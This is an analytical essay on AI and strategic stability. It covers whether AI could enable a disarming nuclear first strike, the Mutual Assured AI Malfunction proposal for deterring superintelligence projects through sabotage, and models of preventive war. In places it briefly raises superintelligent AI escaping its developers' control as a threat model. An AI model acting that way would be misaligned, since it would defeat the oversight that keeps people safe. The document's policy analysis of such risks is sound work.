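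People have predicted perfect surveillance before. In 1996 the US Air Force chief of staff, Ronald Fogelman, said that in the first quarter of the 21st century it would become possible to find and target anything that moved on the earth's surface. That period has ended, and the Modern War Institute at West Point reports that Russian and Ukrainian forces have both used large numbers of decoys to make the other side waste ammunition. AI may do better than the technology Fogelman had in mind, but his forecast is a reason to be careful with new forecasts.

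Submarines are harder to find than anything on land. Seawater blocks radar, the search area covers tens of millions of square miles, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with one another. But Winter-Levy says that the US Navy was quite good at tracking Soviet submarines from the 1960s to the 1980s, because they were noisy and had to pass through narrow stretches of sea to reach the open ocean. The Soviet Union was slow to adapt. So submarines can become vulnerable for a time, although the United States never came close to being able to destroy the whole Soviet force.

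### Command systems and missile defence

An attacker might not need to find the weapons if it could stop anyone from firing them. Winter-Levy and Lalwani consider cyberattacks on nuclear command systems the most plausible way for AI to affect deterrence, and also the hardest to assess. The American system has more than 150 parts, including satellites, radars and command posts. These use different networks and software, and some may not be digital. Nuclear states also use bunkers, some of them 700 metres underground. An attacker could not test its malware on the real system without appearing to start a war. Even Pimpale, who thinks AI could undermine deterrence, considers it unlikely that an attacker could hack early-warning systems outright. He expects AI to be more useful for confusing or delaying them.

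Some states have also prepared for the loss of their commanders. British submarines carry a "letter of last resort", which may contain the prime minister's instructions to retaliate if Britain has been destroyed. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to ensure retaliation after an attack on its leaders, and Russia reportedly still maintains it. Fearon adds that a disabled command system would probably recover, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before that happened.

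Fearon thinks a near-perfect missile defence would be even harder to achieve than a disarming strike. It would have less than 30 minutes to detect a launch, track perhaps hundreds of objects moving at 20 times the speed of sound, and hit them. AI could help predict the objects' paths and identify decoys. But decoys are often cheaper than interceptors, and a state can build missiles that change course unpredictably. Winter-Levy says the United States is considering spending about $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a system that might stop North Korea's missiles but would not stop an arsenal the size of Russia's.

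A state that could no longer rely on missiles could try to deliver nuclear weapons in other ways, such as by sea. Russia is already pursuing this with Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone that Fearon links to Russian worries about American missile defence. This link suggests that states start looking for alternatives well before a defence is good enough to threaten them.

### The arithmetic of a first strike

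A simple calculation shows why an attacker needs such extraordinary reliability. Suppose the defender has 12 submarines and 100 mobile launchers, and ignore its silos and bombers. The attacker destroys each submarine with probability 0.95 and each launcher with probability 0.99, and what happens to one target has no effect on the others. These numbers are invented, and they are generous to the attacker. Its chance of destroying everything is

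0.95¹² × 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.54 × 0.37 ≈ 0.20.

On average, fewer than two of the 112 targets survive, but at least one survives in four out of five attacks. At least one submarine survives in nearly half of them, and a submarine can carry up to 200 warheads.

If the attacker destroys each target with probability 0.999, its chance of destroying them all rises to 0.999¹¹², or about 0.89, which leaves an 11 percent risk of retaliation. To reduce that risk to 1 percent, it would have to miss each target no more than about once in 11,000 attempts. The defender can offset much of this improvement by adding targets. In the original case, another 100 launchers would cut the attacker's chance of complete success from 20 percent to about 7 percent.

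Missile defence helps the attacker because it can intercept some of the weapons that survive a first strike. If a defence stops 99 percent of warheads, and each launcher carries one warhead and each submarine 100, the attacker's chance of escaping retaliation in the original case rises from 20 percent to about 67 percent. The defence would probably stop the warheads from a few surviving launchers, but it would stop all 100 from a single surviving submarine only 37 percent of the time. A combination of imperfect capabilities could therefore be much more dangerous than any one of them, though even this combination leaves the attacker with a one-in-three risk of losing a city.

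All these figures assume that the outcomes are independent. In a real attack they would not be, because the attacker would use the same satellites and software against many targets, and the defender's weapons would depend on some of the same commanders and communications.

This can help the attacker. Suppose that, in the original case without missile defence, the attacker also has a 50 percent chance of disabling the command system so thoroughly that no surviving weapon can fire. Its chance of escaping retaliation rises from 20 percent to about 60 percent, because half the time the weapons it missed can't be fired. Arrangements like Perimeter and the letters of last resort are meant to make it unlikely that an attack on the command system would stop every surviving weapon from firing.

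A shared failure can also ruin an attack. Suppose the attacker's planners estimated a 0.999 chance of success per target by assuming that their software can tell real weapons from decoys. If there is a 10 percent chance that it cannot, and that this would make the attack fail, the overall chance of success drops from 89 percent to about 80 percent. The risk of retaliation nearly doubles, and the retaliation would be far worse because one mistake would spare many weapons. An attempt to disable the command system could backfire if the defender noticed it and dispersed its launchers. Without a rehearsal, the planners would have no good way to measure these risks.

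The calculation does not measure how much risk a leader would accept. An 11 percent chance of nuclear retaliation should be more than enough to deter an attack in peacetime, but it might not deter a leader convinced the other side is about to strike anyway.

### Could AI move faster than the defenders?

Most arguments that deterrence will survive assume the defender has time to respond. Winter-Levy and Lalwani think the outcome depends on whether AI produces military advantage faster than threatened states can adapt. If it does, those states could go through periods without a secure second strike. This could happen because AI goes from below human level to far above it within months, or because a government is slow to react.

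Some kinds of progress would give the defender more warning than others. Filling the oceans with sensors or building tens of thousands of interceptors would take years, and other countries would see it happening. But they may not notice if a country finds a much better way to analyse the data it already has. The same is probably true of new ways to break into command systems. A sudden, secret improvement in finding weapons is therefore more worrying than the huge construction projects that Pimpale describes. Even so, it would give the attacker only part of what it needs, because the missile defence that could intercept the surviving missiles would still take years to build.

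Rapid progress would not remove the attacker's own delays either. Its armed forces would have to test the new system, change their plans and persuade the country's leader to trust it. Lalwani doubts that a president would simply believe a claim that an AI system had located all of China's nuclear weapons with certainty. Domestic politics may also restrain the attacker. The United States had nuclear weapons for several years before the Soviet Union did and never used them against it, partly because American leaders did not think the public would tolerate such an attack.

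Defenders also don't need the best AI to protect themselves, because many useful countermeasures, such as the netting, are cheap and old-fashioned. This is probably the strongest reason to expect deterrence to survive, but it holds only if governments take the threat seriously before they have proof of it.

### Why partial erosion still matters

If AI let an attacker destroy 90 percent of a rival's nuclear weapons, little would change according to the classic theory of mutual assured destruction, because the remaining 10 percent could still devastate the attacker. Supporters of damage limitation disagree because they think losing twenty cities is far worse than losing two, and that a state's threats to escalate are more believable if it can limit the damage. Winter-Levy notes that damage limitation has long been American policy, even though most academics favour the classic view. A government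 that pursues damage limitation has a reason to want better ways of finding enemy weapons, even if it never expects to find them all.

The rival would have to respond. It could build more warheads and launchers, spread them out, or make its mobile launchers faster. It could also let lower-ranking officers order a launch in case an attack cuts off the leadership. All of these steps would help its forces survive but make accidents more likely. In this security dilemma, both states could keep a secure second strike and still end up poorer and in more danger. Pimpale expects the changes to begin as soon as governments believe the new capability is coming, before anyone has it. The same belief could give a threatened state a reason to attack first.

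Crises would probably be the most dangerous time. Fearon thinks a planned attack outside a crisis is unlikely, because few leaders would see enough to gain from it. He worries more about a crisis in which each side fears that the other will strike first. If a state expects to lose most of its weapons in a first strike, waiting becomes more dangerous, and its rival knows this. A small increase in the chance that a first strike would succeed could then matter a great deal, even if the strike would still almost certainly fail to disarm the other side.

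More uncertainty might also make leaders cautious. If AI produces many convincing decoys and false signals, no attacker can be confident of success, which should weaken the temptation to strike first. The Modern War Institute essay makes this point but adds that constant uncertainty about the nuclear balance could encourage arms racing and more aggressive spying. It is hard to say which effect would be stronger. Fear of losing a command system seems to push some states towards automation. North Korea said in 2022 that if an attack endangered its nuclear command, it would launch a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately".

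The United States and China have both committed to keeping humans in control of nuclear decisions. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* calls this principle necessary but insufficient, because governments have not agreed on what it means or on how to hold one another to it. A human could still approve every launch while relying on an AI system to judge whether an attack was under way. Horowitz (2026) suggests that states seem less likely to use AI in ways that could speed up escalation when they are more confident in their second strike. If that is right, a state that uses its lead in AI to hunt for a rival's submarines may push the rival into handing more of its nuclear decisions to machines.

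## Can states deter each other from building superintelligence?

If a state trails in AI, its nuclear weapons protect it only as long as it can count on being able to retaliate. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that states will rely on that ability for their survival. They expect the trailing state to sabotage the leader's AI project before it succeeds. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD).

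### What MAIM proposes

A state racing to build superintelligence may become strong enough to dominate all others if it keeps control of what it builds. If it loses control, the AI may endanger every country, including its own. Other states are in danger either way, so they have a reason to stop the project even if they can't tell which outcome is more likely. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to MAIM's critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) add that the prospect of losing control would alarm even the racing state's allies.

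A government that expected to lose control of its AI would have its own reason to stop, so other states would need to do little to deter it. A government that thought it could keep control, or would rather risk losing it than come second, would be harder to deter. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials in a race might accept a double-digit percentage chance of losing control. By contrast, before the first nuclear test, the physicist Arthur Compton put the acceptable risk of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million.

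The paper arranges the ways a state could interfere with a rival's project as a ladder, from least to most drastic. Espionage comes first, followed by covert sabotage, such as degrading a training run, and then open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply. Physical attacks on the same targets come next, and the last step is wider hostilities, including threats against targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think physical attacks would probably be unnecessary.

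*Superintelligence Strategy* calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) the default because it needs no treaty. The paper argues that AI projects are fairly easy to sabotage and very hard to protect. An underground data centre could take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, and the project's total cost could reach several hundred billion dollars. It would still be exposed to hackers and disloyal staff, and rivals could attack it during construction. A government that understood this would not attempt a bid for dominance, because it would expect to fail. The paper uses this argument against a US congressional commission's proposal for a Manhattan Project to build superintelligence, adding that satellites would easily spot such a project and that China would respond before it was finished.

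Even so, Hendrycks and colleagues think states would have to maintain the standoff. They want an understanding that nobody will fortify large data centres, similar to the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, in which the superpowers limited their missile defences so that each stayed vulnerable to the other. They also want states to build large data centres far from cities and to explain the ladder to one another in advance, so that nobody mistakes a cyberattack on an AI project for the start of a war. Inspections could help spare data centres that only run consumer services from attack. The standoff is meant to last only until states can agree on a safer way to develop AI, not for decades.

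### Description, forecast or recommendation

*Superintelligence Strategy* claims that MAIM "already describes" the position of the AI superpowers. In TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, the same three authors make the weaker claim that they expect MAIM to become the default as countries become aware of the possibility. They also think states should try to preserve it, which is a recommendation and needs a different defence from a description or a prediction.

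Delaney (2025), in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, separates the prediction from the recommendation. Delaney works at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, and ASI is short for artificial superintelligence. For simplicity, he assumes that the United States leads and China is the potential saboteur. He thinks there is about a 70 percent chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone has superintelligence. If China does expect this, he puts the chance that its sabotage delays American AI by at least six months at 60 percent. If that happens too, he thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the United States backs down rather than risk a world war. The chance of all three is

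0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.25.

These are one analyst's judgements, and small changes in them change the answer a lot. Estimates of 80 percent at each step would give 51 percent, and estimates of 50 percent would give about 13 percent.

The calculation also leaves out the case in which deterrence works best, where American leaders expect sabotage and therefore never race. Delaney's second step requires China to carry out sabotage, so it would be false in this case because China would have no need to attack. His 25 percent is closer to the chance that China successfully compels the United States to slow down. The chance that fear of sabotage influences American policy in some way could be higher, and Delaney notes that the United States might decide not to race visibly if it expected to back down.

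Delaney thinks that whether states should want MAIM depends on how bad a nuclear war would be, how likely developers are to make superintelligence safe without extra time, and how much one minds China sharing power with the United States. Someone who thinks safety requires a long pause might accept some sabotage to get one. A supporter of MAIM would put data centres in remote places and forgo the strictest cybersecurity, while an opponent would harden and disperse them and threaten severe retaliation against saboteurs.

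### How MAIM differs from mutual assured destruction

The resemblance in the names hides large differences.

| | Mutual assured destruction | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What states try to deter | A nuclear attack | A bid for AI dominance |
| When they respond | After the attack begins | Before the project succeeds |
| How the threat works | Punishment | Mainly denial, with punishment higher up the ladder |
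| What they need to detect | Missiles in flight | Research inside data centres |
| What has to stay vulnerable | Cities | AI projects |
| What counts as success | No nuclear war, for as long as possible | Some years without a destabilising project |

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr objects that mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) "inverts the true logic" of mutual assured destruction (MAD). He argues that the United States and the Soviet Union avoided war with each other because neither could gain by striking first, whereas under MAIM each side threatens to strike first.

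Hendrycks and Khoja accept that MAIM relies on pre-emption, which they compare to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They say that the parallel with MAD was only a teaching aid, so critics should not reject MAIM for failing to meet MAD's conditions. This seems fair, but it also means that MAD's record is not evidence that MAIM would work. Most of what they call pre-emption would be preventive attack, because a rival training an AI system has not begun an attack. They would reply that a bid for total dominance can be considered an act of war.

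MAIM does have something like a secure second strike. If China sabotaged an American data centre, the United States would still have the hackers and missiles to sabotage a Chinese one in return. One defender of MAIM makes a similar point in the comments below Wildeford and Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. The threat of retaliation should discourage a state from crippling its rival's project and then racing ahead alone. It gives much less protection against a country without a major AI project of its own. Delaney suggests that Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage American AI because Russia cannot otherwise compete.

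The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, has tested MAIM more systematically. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) draws seven conditions from the literature on deterrence:

1. Nobody can take the unwanted action without crossing the red line.
2. The deterring state can monitor the red line.
3. It can communicate the red line clearly.
4. The target believes that it has the capability to carry out its threat.
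5. The target believes that it has the will to do so.
6. The threatened cost outweighs what the target could gain.
7. The target responds to costs and benefits.

MIRI finds problems with MAIM on all of these points, and considers the lack of a usable red line the most serious. It does not oppose coercion in itself. Its essay opens with a 2023 proposal by MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky that countries agree to a moratorium on frontier AI and be willing to bomb a data centre that violates it.

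### Drawing a red line through gradual progress

Hendrycks's example of a red line is a fleet of thousands of AI systems doing fully automated AI research. MIRI objects that this line would leave other states very little time to respond, and doubts that anyone could tell when a developer had crossed it. A model that gets better at programming usually gets better at AI research too, even if its developers weren't aiming for that. Developers can also improve a model considerably after its main training run. A state could therefore approach the line in steps too small to justify an attack. For example, the share of Anthropic's AI research that Claude leads has risen steeply, according to the company's figures, but no percentage clearly marks the point at which China should act.

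Hendrycks and Khoja reply that, according to most projections, automated research would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would give rivals time to intervene. They also deny that a red line has to be precise. American generals have never specified how destructive a cyberattack would have to be to provoke a nuclear response, yet nobody has taken down the American power grid with one. States could clarify their limits through regular talks. If the talks failed, a state could use a small act of sabotage to signal that its rival had gone too far.

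A vague red line can deter, but deterring people with one is harder when their normal work takes them closer to it every month. A government can go about its ordinary business without coming near a devastating attack on the American grid. AI companies, however, have commercial reasons to improve their coding models, and whenever they do, they move towards automated research.

MIRI would draw the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of compute that frontier AI needs. Other states could detect this activity more easily and would have more time to react. But this line would also rule out a lot of useful AI that threatens nobody, so governments would have less reason to accept it.

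### Watching a rival's research

Even a clear red line cannot deter a rival if nobody can see when it is crossed. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold describes two ways the United States could misjudge China's progress. It might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud-computing service and wrongly conclude that China was rushing towards superintelligence. Or American spies might miss a new model design that puts China ahead.

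Arnold argues that states can see a rival's data centres and chips but cannot judge its progress from these alone, because better algorithms can matter as much. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with R1, a model that had cost much less to develop than its American counterparts. Progress may also come in bursts too fast for intelligence agencies to follow, and many laboratories at many sites may contribute to it. More spying could provoke a rival, because an agent who can observe an AI project can often steal from it.

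False alarms could be common even if intelligence agencies were very good. Suppose, using invented numbers, that in any given month there is a 1 in 50 chance that a rival is running fully automated research. An agency detects this research 95 percent of the time, and raises a false alarm in 5 percent of the months when there is none. In 1,000 months, it would correctly raise the alarm 19 times and wrongly raise it 49 times, so only 28 percent of its alarms would be real. A government would therefore want more evidence before attacking, but there might not be time to collect it if the project were moving fast.

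Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility is dangerous, but they see it as a problem with racing to superintelligence, and one that MAIM would help to solve. A state that can threaten sabotage can demand inspections in return for not carrying it out. MIRI considers this circular, because a state needs a red line it can monitor before it can make the threat, and it needs the inspections to monitor that line. MIRI thinks states could avoid this problem only by threatening targets that have no clear connection to dangerous AI.

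Espionage is another possible solution. If security at AI companies is as lax as Hendrycks and Khoja claim, foreign intelligence agencies may already know enough to make the first demands. But *Superintelligence Strategy* also recommends that companies protect their models from terrorists and other rogue actors. MAIM would therefore work best if companies could keep out terrorists but not foreign intelligence agencies. Delaney accepts this when he lists forgoing the highest level of cybersecurity among the policies that suit MAIM, though any government would find that policy awkward to defend in public.

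### Does sabotage stop a project or only delay it?

MIRI doubts that sabotage could stop a determined state. Developers watch their training runs closely and can go back to an earlier saved version if something goes wrong. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear enrichment plant, probably affected only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have. Mazarr argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

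Hendrycks and Khoja say that frontier AI depends on enormous data centres, which are hard to put underground, and on supply chains so fragile that a powerful state could block them for months or years. The two sides of this debate may be thinking of different tasks, since stopping one training run might require attacking only a few sites, while preventing a country from ever trying again would require attacking many more.

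Tabletop exercises, in which people act out a future crisis, provide a little evidence. In his essay for MIRI, David Abecassis reports on two of them, *Superintelligence Rising* and *AI 2027*. The American and Chinese sides often covertly sabotaged each other's AI projects. Both projects slowed down, but neither stopped. Abecassis had not yet seen a game in which espionage, cyberattacks or even physical strikes halted AI development.

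Abecassis calls this a limited sample and doesn't say how many games it includes. The damage an attack does in a game also depends on what the organisers think is realistic, so the exercises cannot show whether real sabotage would work. They are slightly better evidence about what players choose to do, though no player was risking a real war. In these games, the risk of sabotage did not deter either side from developing AI, and the risk of retaliation did not deter either side from sabotage.

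A delay might still be enough to prevent one state from dominating. If the United States is six months ahead and sabotage delays it by six months, the two countries are level. If sabotage delays it by a year, China is six months ahead and the United States has a reason to sabotage China. If both are delayed by six months, the gap doesn't change. To stay level, each country would have to attack repeatedly and judge accurately how long each attack would delay the other. A delay does less to prevent a loss of control over AI, because either country could still lose control later. It helps only if someone uses the extra time to make AI safer.

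### Would anyone carry out the threat?

A state might have the means to sabotage a rival but be afraid to use them. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders might decide they would rather risk American domination than nuclear war. The United States could strengthen this fear by committing in advance to massive retaliation for any attack on its AI projects.

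Defenders of MAIM answer that a state can start with small acts of sabotage rather than a missile strike, showing that it is serious while leaving the rival time to back down. But the rival can respond to each act with one of its own. Kluth's *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors* compares the AI rivalry to Schelling's picture of two enemies holding matches in a room full of gasoline. Neither can credibly threaten to strike a match, because both would die, but each can make an accident more likely and hope that the other gives in.

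If a standoff over superintelligence works like Fearon's auction, the state threatening sabotage might have the advantage, because it would care more about avoiding domination than the leading state would care about a chance to dominate. That advantage disappears if the leading state believes that stopping would leave it at its rival's mercy.

Wildeford and Delaney also think it matters that states can usually tell who launched a nuclear attack, while a cyberattack can be hard to trace. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM doesn't need attribution, because a government may give up on a project it expects to fail even if it can't tell who would sabotage it. That is true of denial, but they also want sabotage to communicate a state's growing alarm, which covert sabotage does badly. Hendrycks and colleagues note that training runs often go wrong for ordinary reasons, which helps to hide an attack.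 If the developers think they have found a bug, they won't realise anyone has warned them. If they suspect an attack but blame the wrong country, the warning could start a conflict with a state that had done nothing.

### Would losing a project deter anyone?

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, made an early objection that would apply even if sabotage always worked. A state loses its AI project whether it gives in to the threat or ignores it and is sabotaged. If the two losses are about the same, the state might as well go ahead with the project.

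How much this matters depends on the chance that sabotage succeeds. Call that chance *s*. Let *V* be what the state would gain by completing the project, and *K* how much worse off it would be if it tried and failed than if it had never tried. A state that simply weighs expected gains against expected losses will hold back only if *sK* is larger than (1 − *s*)*V*, which means that

*s* > *V* / (*V* + *K*).

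If success is worth 20 times as much as the cost of failure, sabotage has to work more than 95 percent of the time. If it is worth four times as much, 80 percent is enough. Rehman and colleagues in effect argue that *K* is close to zero, in which case sabotage would have to be almost certain to work.

Saboteurs could make failure worse by threatening to attack other things too. MIRI thinks MAIM would probably have to rely on such threats, which would make it more dangerous because threats of punishment tend to escalate conflicts more than threats of denial do. A less dangerous way to raise *K* is to offer something in return for restraint. If China agreed to limit its AI development whenever the United States did, an American government that raced and failed would lose that agreement as well as its project. Delaney thinks a China worried enough to resort to sabotage would probably accept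 such limits. Assurance may be as important to MAIM as the threat, but MIRI's list of conditions does not include it.

Governments don't always follow expected value, though. MIRI notes that cautious leaders might give up a project that is likely to fail, even if success would be extremely valuable. Frightened leaders might race instead because they expect the worst of their rival. A government might also avoid interfering with its AI companies for fear of hurting its chance to win.

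Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that MAIM would be useful even if a rival insisted on racing. Threats aimed specifically at fully automated research could steer the rival towards less risky methods. It would have to divert money from research to protecting its data centres. And if it rejected every request for talks and inspections, other states would know what it intended. This claim is more modest than the claim that MAIM is a stable equilibrium, and easier to believe. But protecting the data centres would also make mild forms of sabotage less effective, so a state that still wanted to stop the project might have to use more violent ones.

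### Which problems come from MAIM and which from the race

Hendrycks and Khoja complain that critics often blame MAIM for dangers that any race to superintelligence would create, and they are right about several of these dangers. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue that if states believe AGI would let its owner dominate everyone else, they have an incentive to go to war to keep a rival from getting it. Even if nobody had proposed MAIM, states would have that incentive and poor information about each other's research, and a sudden breakthrough could still surprise them.

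Other objections apply to MAIM in particular. A government could protect its data centres and promise not to attack a rival's, rather than leave its own exposed and threaten an attack. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to pre-empt each other's AI progress, and that both make their societies and AI infrastructure more resilient. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also recommends resilience. To show that MAIM is the best option, its defenders need to show that it is better than these alternatives, not just better than an uncontrolled race.

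Much of this disagreement is about how quickly AI will improve. Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps and at different times in different fields, so that no country gets a chance to dominate the rest all at once. If he is right, MAIM has little to prevent, and its threats could start a war needlessly. He and his RAND colleagues warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". If AI instead went from roughly human level to superintelligence in days, a rival would probably not notice in time to sabotage anything.

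MAIM therefore makes most sense between these extremes, where progress is fast enough to give the leader a decisive advantage but slow enough for others to see it coming. Delaney thinks a transition lasting months to years would probably qualify. Resilience is also least reassuring then, because protecting an American data centre would make an attack less tempting but would also protect an American bid for dominance, which China would fear.

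### What governments have said and done

If MAIM already described the world, governments would avoid appearing to seek dominance through AI. Mazarr sees little sign that Washington or Beijing thinks this way. He says American officials assume they are ahead and can stay there. According to most reports he has seen, Chinese experts expect a gradual competition in which using AI widely matters as much as having the best models.

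American statements since late 2025 also describe AI as a race. Common Dreams' *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence* (2026), an opinion piece hostile to Trump, collects several of them. In November 2025, an executive order launching the Genesis Mission described a race for global technological dominance and compared the task to the Manhattan Project. In September 2026, after Anthropic's chief executive had called on the industry to slow down, a reporter asked President Trump whether it should. He answered that the United States was ahead of China and that "whoever wins AI wins".

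A government that felt deterred would probably not talk like this, but political slogans are weak evidence. "Winning AI" might only mean having the most successful companies, and Chinese leaders may not take it as a plan to build superintelligence and dominate them. Any covert sabotage may also leave no public trace. The statements count against the claim that MAIM is already in force, but are little help in predicting whether it will emerge once governments think superintelligence is close. A Chinese warning about a specific American project, or an American decision to slow one down for fear of sabotage, would be much stronger evidence that MAIM had emerged.

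## Could fear of a rival's AI lead to a preventive attack?

Even without a doctrine such as MAIM, a government might attack a rival's AI programme because it expects to be much weaker in a few years and prefers to fight now. This seems irrational at first, because war destroys things that both sides value, so both should prefer to agree on the outcome they expect without fighting.

Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), gives two main reasons why rational governments sometimes fail to find such an agreement. The first is that governments know things about their own strength and resolve that their rivals don't, and they have an incentive to bluff. The second is a commitment problem. A rising state might like to promise that it won't press its advantage later, since this could spare it an attack now, but nobody can enforce the promise. Both sides can foresee that the state will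 demand more once it is stronger, because its rival will then accept worse terms rather than fight.

On this account, a declining state may attack because it expects to have to accept worse peace terms later, even if it does not fear an invasion. Fearon's example is the 1991 war over Kuwait. Even if Iraq had gone on to conquer Saudi Arabia, it would not have invaded the United States, but it would have gained a great deal of bargaining power over a country that relied on oil. The argument does not require aggressive leaders or misunderstandings, because the states in Fearon's model understand each other perfectly. Better intelligence and franker diplomacy would therefore not remove the reason to attack. China could be sure that the United States would never invade it and still have a reason to attack American AI projects, if it expected to lose every later dispute.

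### When attacking pays

In Fearon's model, two states divide something worth 1 in every period. The rising state proposes a division, and the declining state either accepts it or fights. The winner of a war takes everything from then on. The rising state would win a war now with probability *p*₁, and from the next period onwards with a higher probability, *p*₂. War lowers the declining state's payoff by *c*. Both states value each period at a fraction δ of the one before, so having all of it forever is worth 1/(1 − δ).

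If the declining state fights now, it can expect

(1 − *p*₁)/(1 − δ) − *c*.

If it waits, the most the rising state can give it in the first period is everything, which is worth 1. After that, the rising state will take as much as it can without provoking a war, which is *p*₂ + *c*(1 − δ) in each period, and leave the rest. Comparing the two options shows that an attack pays when

δ*p*₂ − *p*₁ > *c*(1 − δ)².

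In words, the declining state attacks if it expects to lose a lot of power and war is cheap by comparison.

Suppose δ is 0.9, so everything at stake is worth 10, and each side would have an even chance of winning a war now. The table shows what the declining state can expect.

| Rising state's later chance of winning | Cost of war | Value of attacking now | Most it can get by waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
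| 0.55 | 1 | 4 | 4.15 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 50 | −45 | 1 |

When war costs 1, the right-hand side of the inequality is 0.01, and the declining state attacks if the left-hand side is larger. A rise to 0.55 makes the left-hand side −0.005, so the state waits. A rise to 0.9 makes it 0.31, so the state attacks.

In this example, once war costs more than 4, no rise in the rival's power is large enough to justify attacking. The inequality can be misleading at such high costs. With a cost of 5, the threshold is 0.05, and 0.31 still exceeds it, so an attack seems justified. But that result depends on the rising state demanding 1.4 in every later period, when there is only 1 to take. The table uses the correct limit.

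A war that ended in nuclear retaliation would cost far more than that, so a rival's secure second strike should rule out an open attack. This is less certain with AI, for two reasons. First, the worst peace in the model is worth zero, but a government that thought a rival's superintelligence would destroy it, or escape control and kill everyone, would give peace a large negative value and might see even a terrible war as the smaller loss. Second, sabotage may not provoke nuclear retaliation, in which case its expected cost is low again.

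The speed of the change matters as much as its size. Suppose war costs 1 and the rising state's chance of winning goes from 0.5 to 0.9 in eight equal steps instead of one. If the declining state applies the same test at each step, it never attacks, because the rising state can always concede enough in the current period to make up for the next small loss. In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) finds that large, rapid shifts in power are a common mechanism behind preventive war and several other kinds of conflict. Governments have time to bargain over a lead in AI if it takes a decade to turn into military power, but they may not if automated research shortens the change to a few months.

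### What past cases suggest

Fear of decline has a long record as a cause of war. Fearon quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor's claim that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. Fearon himself concludes that in 1914 the fear of decline made Berlin more willing to risk war but probably did not cause the war by itself. German leaders feared the growth of Russian military power, and Russia could not credibly promise to hold back in the Balkans once it was stronger. But the Germans also seem to have hoped, at the start of the crisis, that Russia would back down.

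Attacks on nuclear programmes are a closer parallel to attacks on AI. After 1945 some American officers and officials wanted to strike the Soviet Union before it could build a large arsenal. The planning document NSC-68 rejected the idea in 1950, even though the United States expected to lose a great deal of relative power. It argued that atomic bombing alone would not make Moscow surrender, that Soviet forces could still dominate most of Eurasia, and that many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant.

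The Kennedy administration seriously considered stopping China's nuclear programme and in 1963 sounded out Moscow, which showed no interest in helping. In September 1964 President Johnson's senior advisers decided they would rather let China test a bomb than strike without provocation, and China tested one the next month. A State Department study had concluded that a Chinese bomb would not change the military balance much.

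Israel made the opposite choice in 1981, when its aircraft destroyed the Osirak reactor near Baghdad. In June 2025 Israel attacked Iran's nuclear programme, and the United States then bombed three of its main sites. The attackers thought an Iraqi or Iranian bomb would greatly weaken their position, and neither Iraq nor Iran could retaliate with nuclear weapons.

These cases fit Fearon's model, but almost any case would. Nobody recorded how leaders rated their later chances of winning, so we can infer a large expected shift in power wherever there was an attack and a small one wherever there wasn't. The cases are also weak evidence on whether attacks work. After Osirak, Iraq began a secret effort to enrich uranium, and historians still argue about whether the raid slowed its progress towards a bomb or sped it up. The safest lesson is that governments have been readier to attack nuclear programmes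 when the target could do little to retaliate. That is somewhat reassuring about open war between the United States and China, but less so about covert action or attacks on weaker countries.

### How likely is an attack over AI?

The most direct study of the question is RAND's *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025). Burdette and Demelash assume rapid progress towards AGI and examine the political consequences. They set out the variables that affect the pressure for preventive war, consider three scenarios, and judge the probability of war to be low in absolute terms. They also think a state would be more likely to go to war to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one.

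Fearon's model suggests one explanation for this second finding, which may seem surprising because most discussion is about desperate states that have fallen behind. Suppose a state with a monopoly on AGI would win a war with probability 0.9 today, but only 0.5 once its rival catches up. With the same δ as before, it would gain from attacking if war cost less than 8 of the 10 at stake. The trailing state in the earlier example would gain only if war cost less than 4, because it has an even chance of losing the war it starts. A monopolist's better weapons might also reduce the cost of the war.

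The United States, however, did not attack the Soviet Union before losing its nuclear monopoly. One case can't settle the question, but it shows that a government may choose not to attack even when it deeply distrusts its rival.

A trailing state may also have better options than attacking. Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist, points out in the volume by Kreps and colleagues that China might be content to let American companies reach AGI first if it expected to copy their work and put it to better use. Sabotaging those companies would then be self-defeating, and spying on them would be a priority. Chinese leaders might also doubt that Washington could control a private company's AGI.

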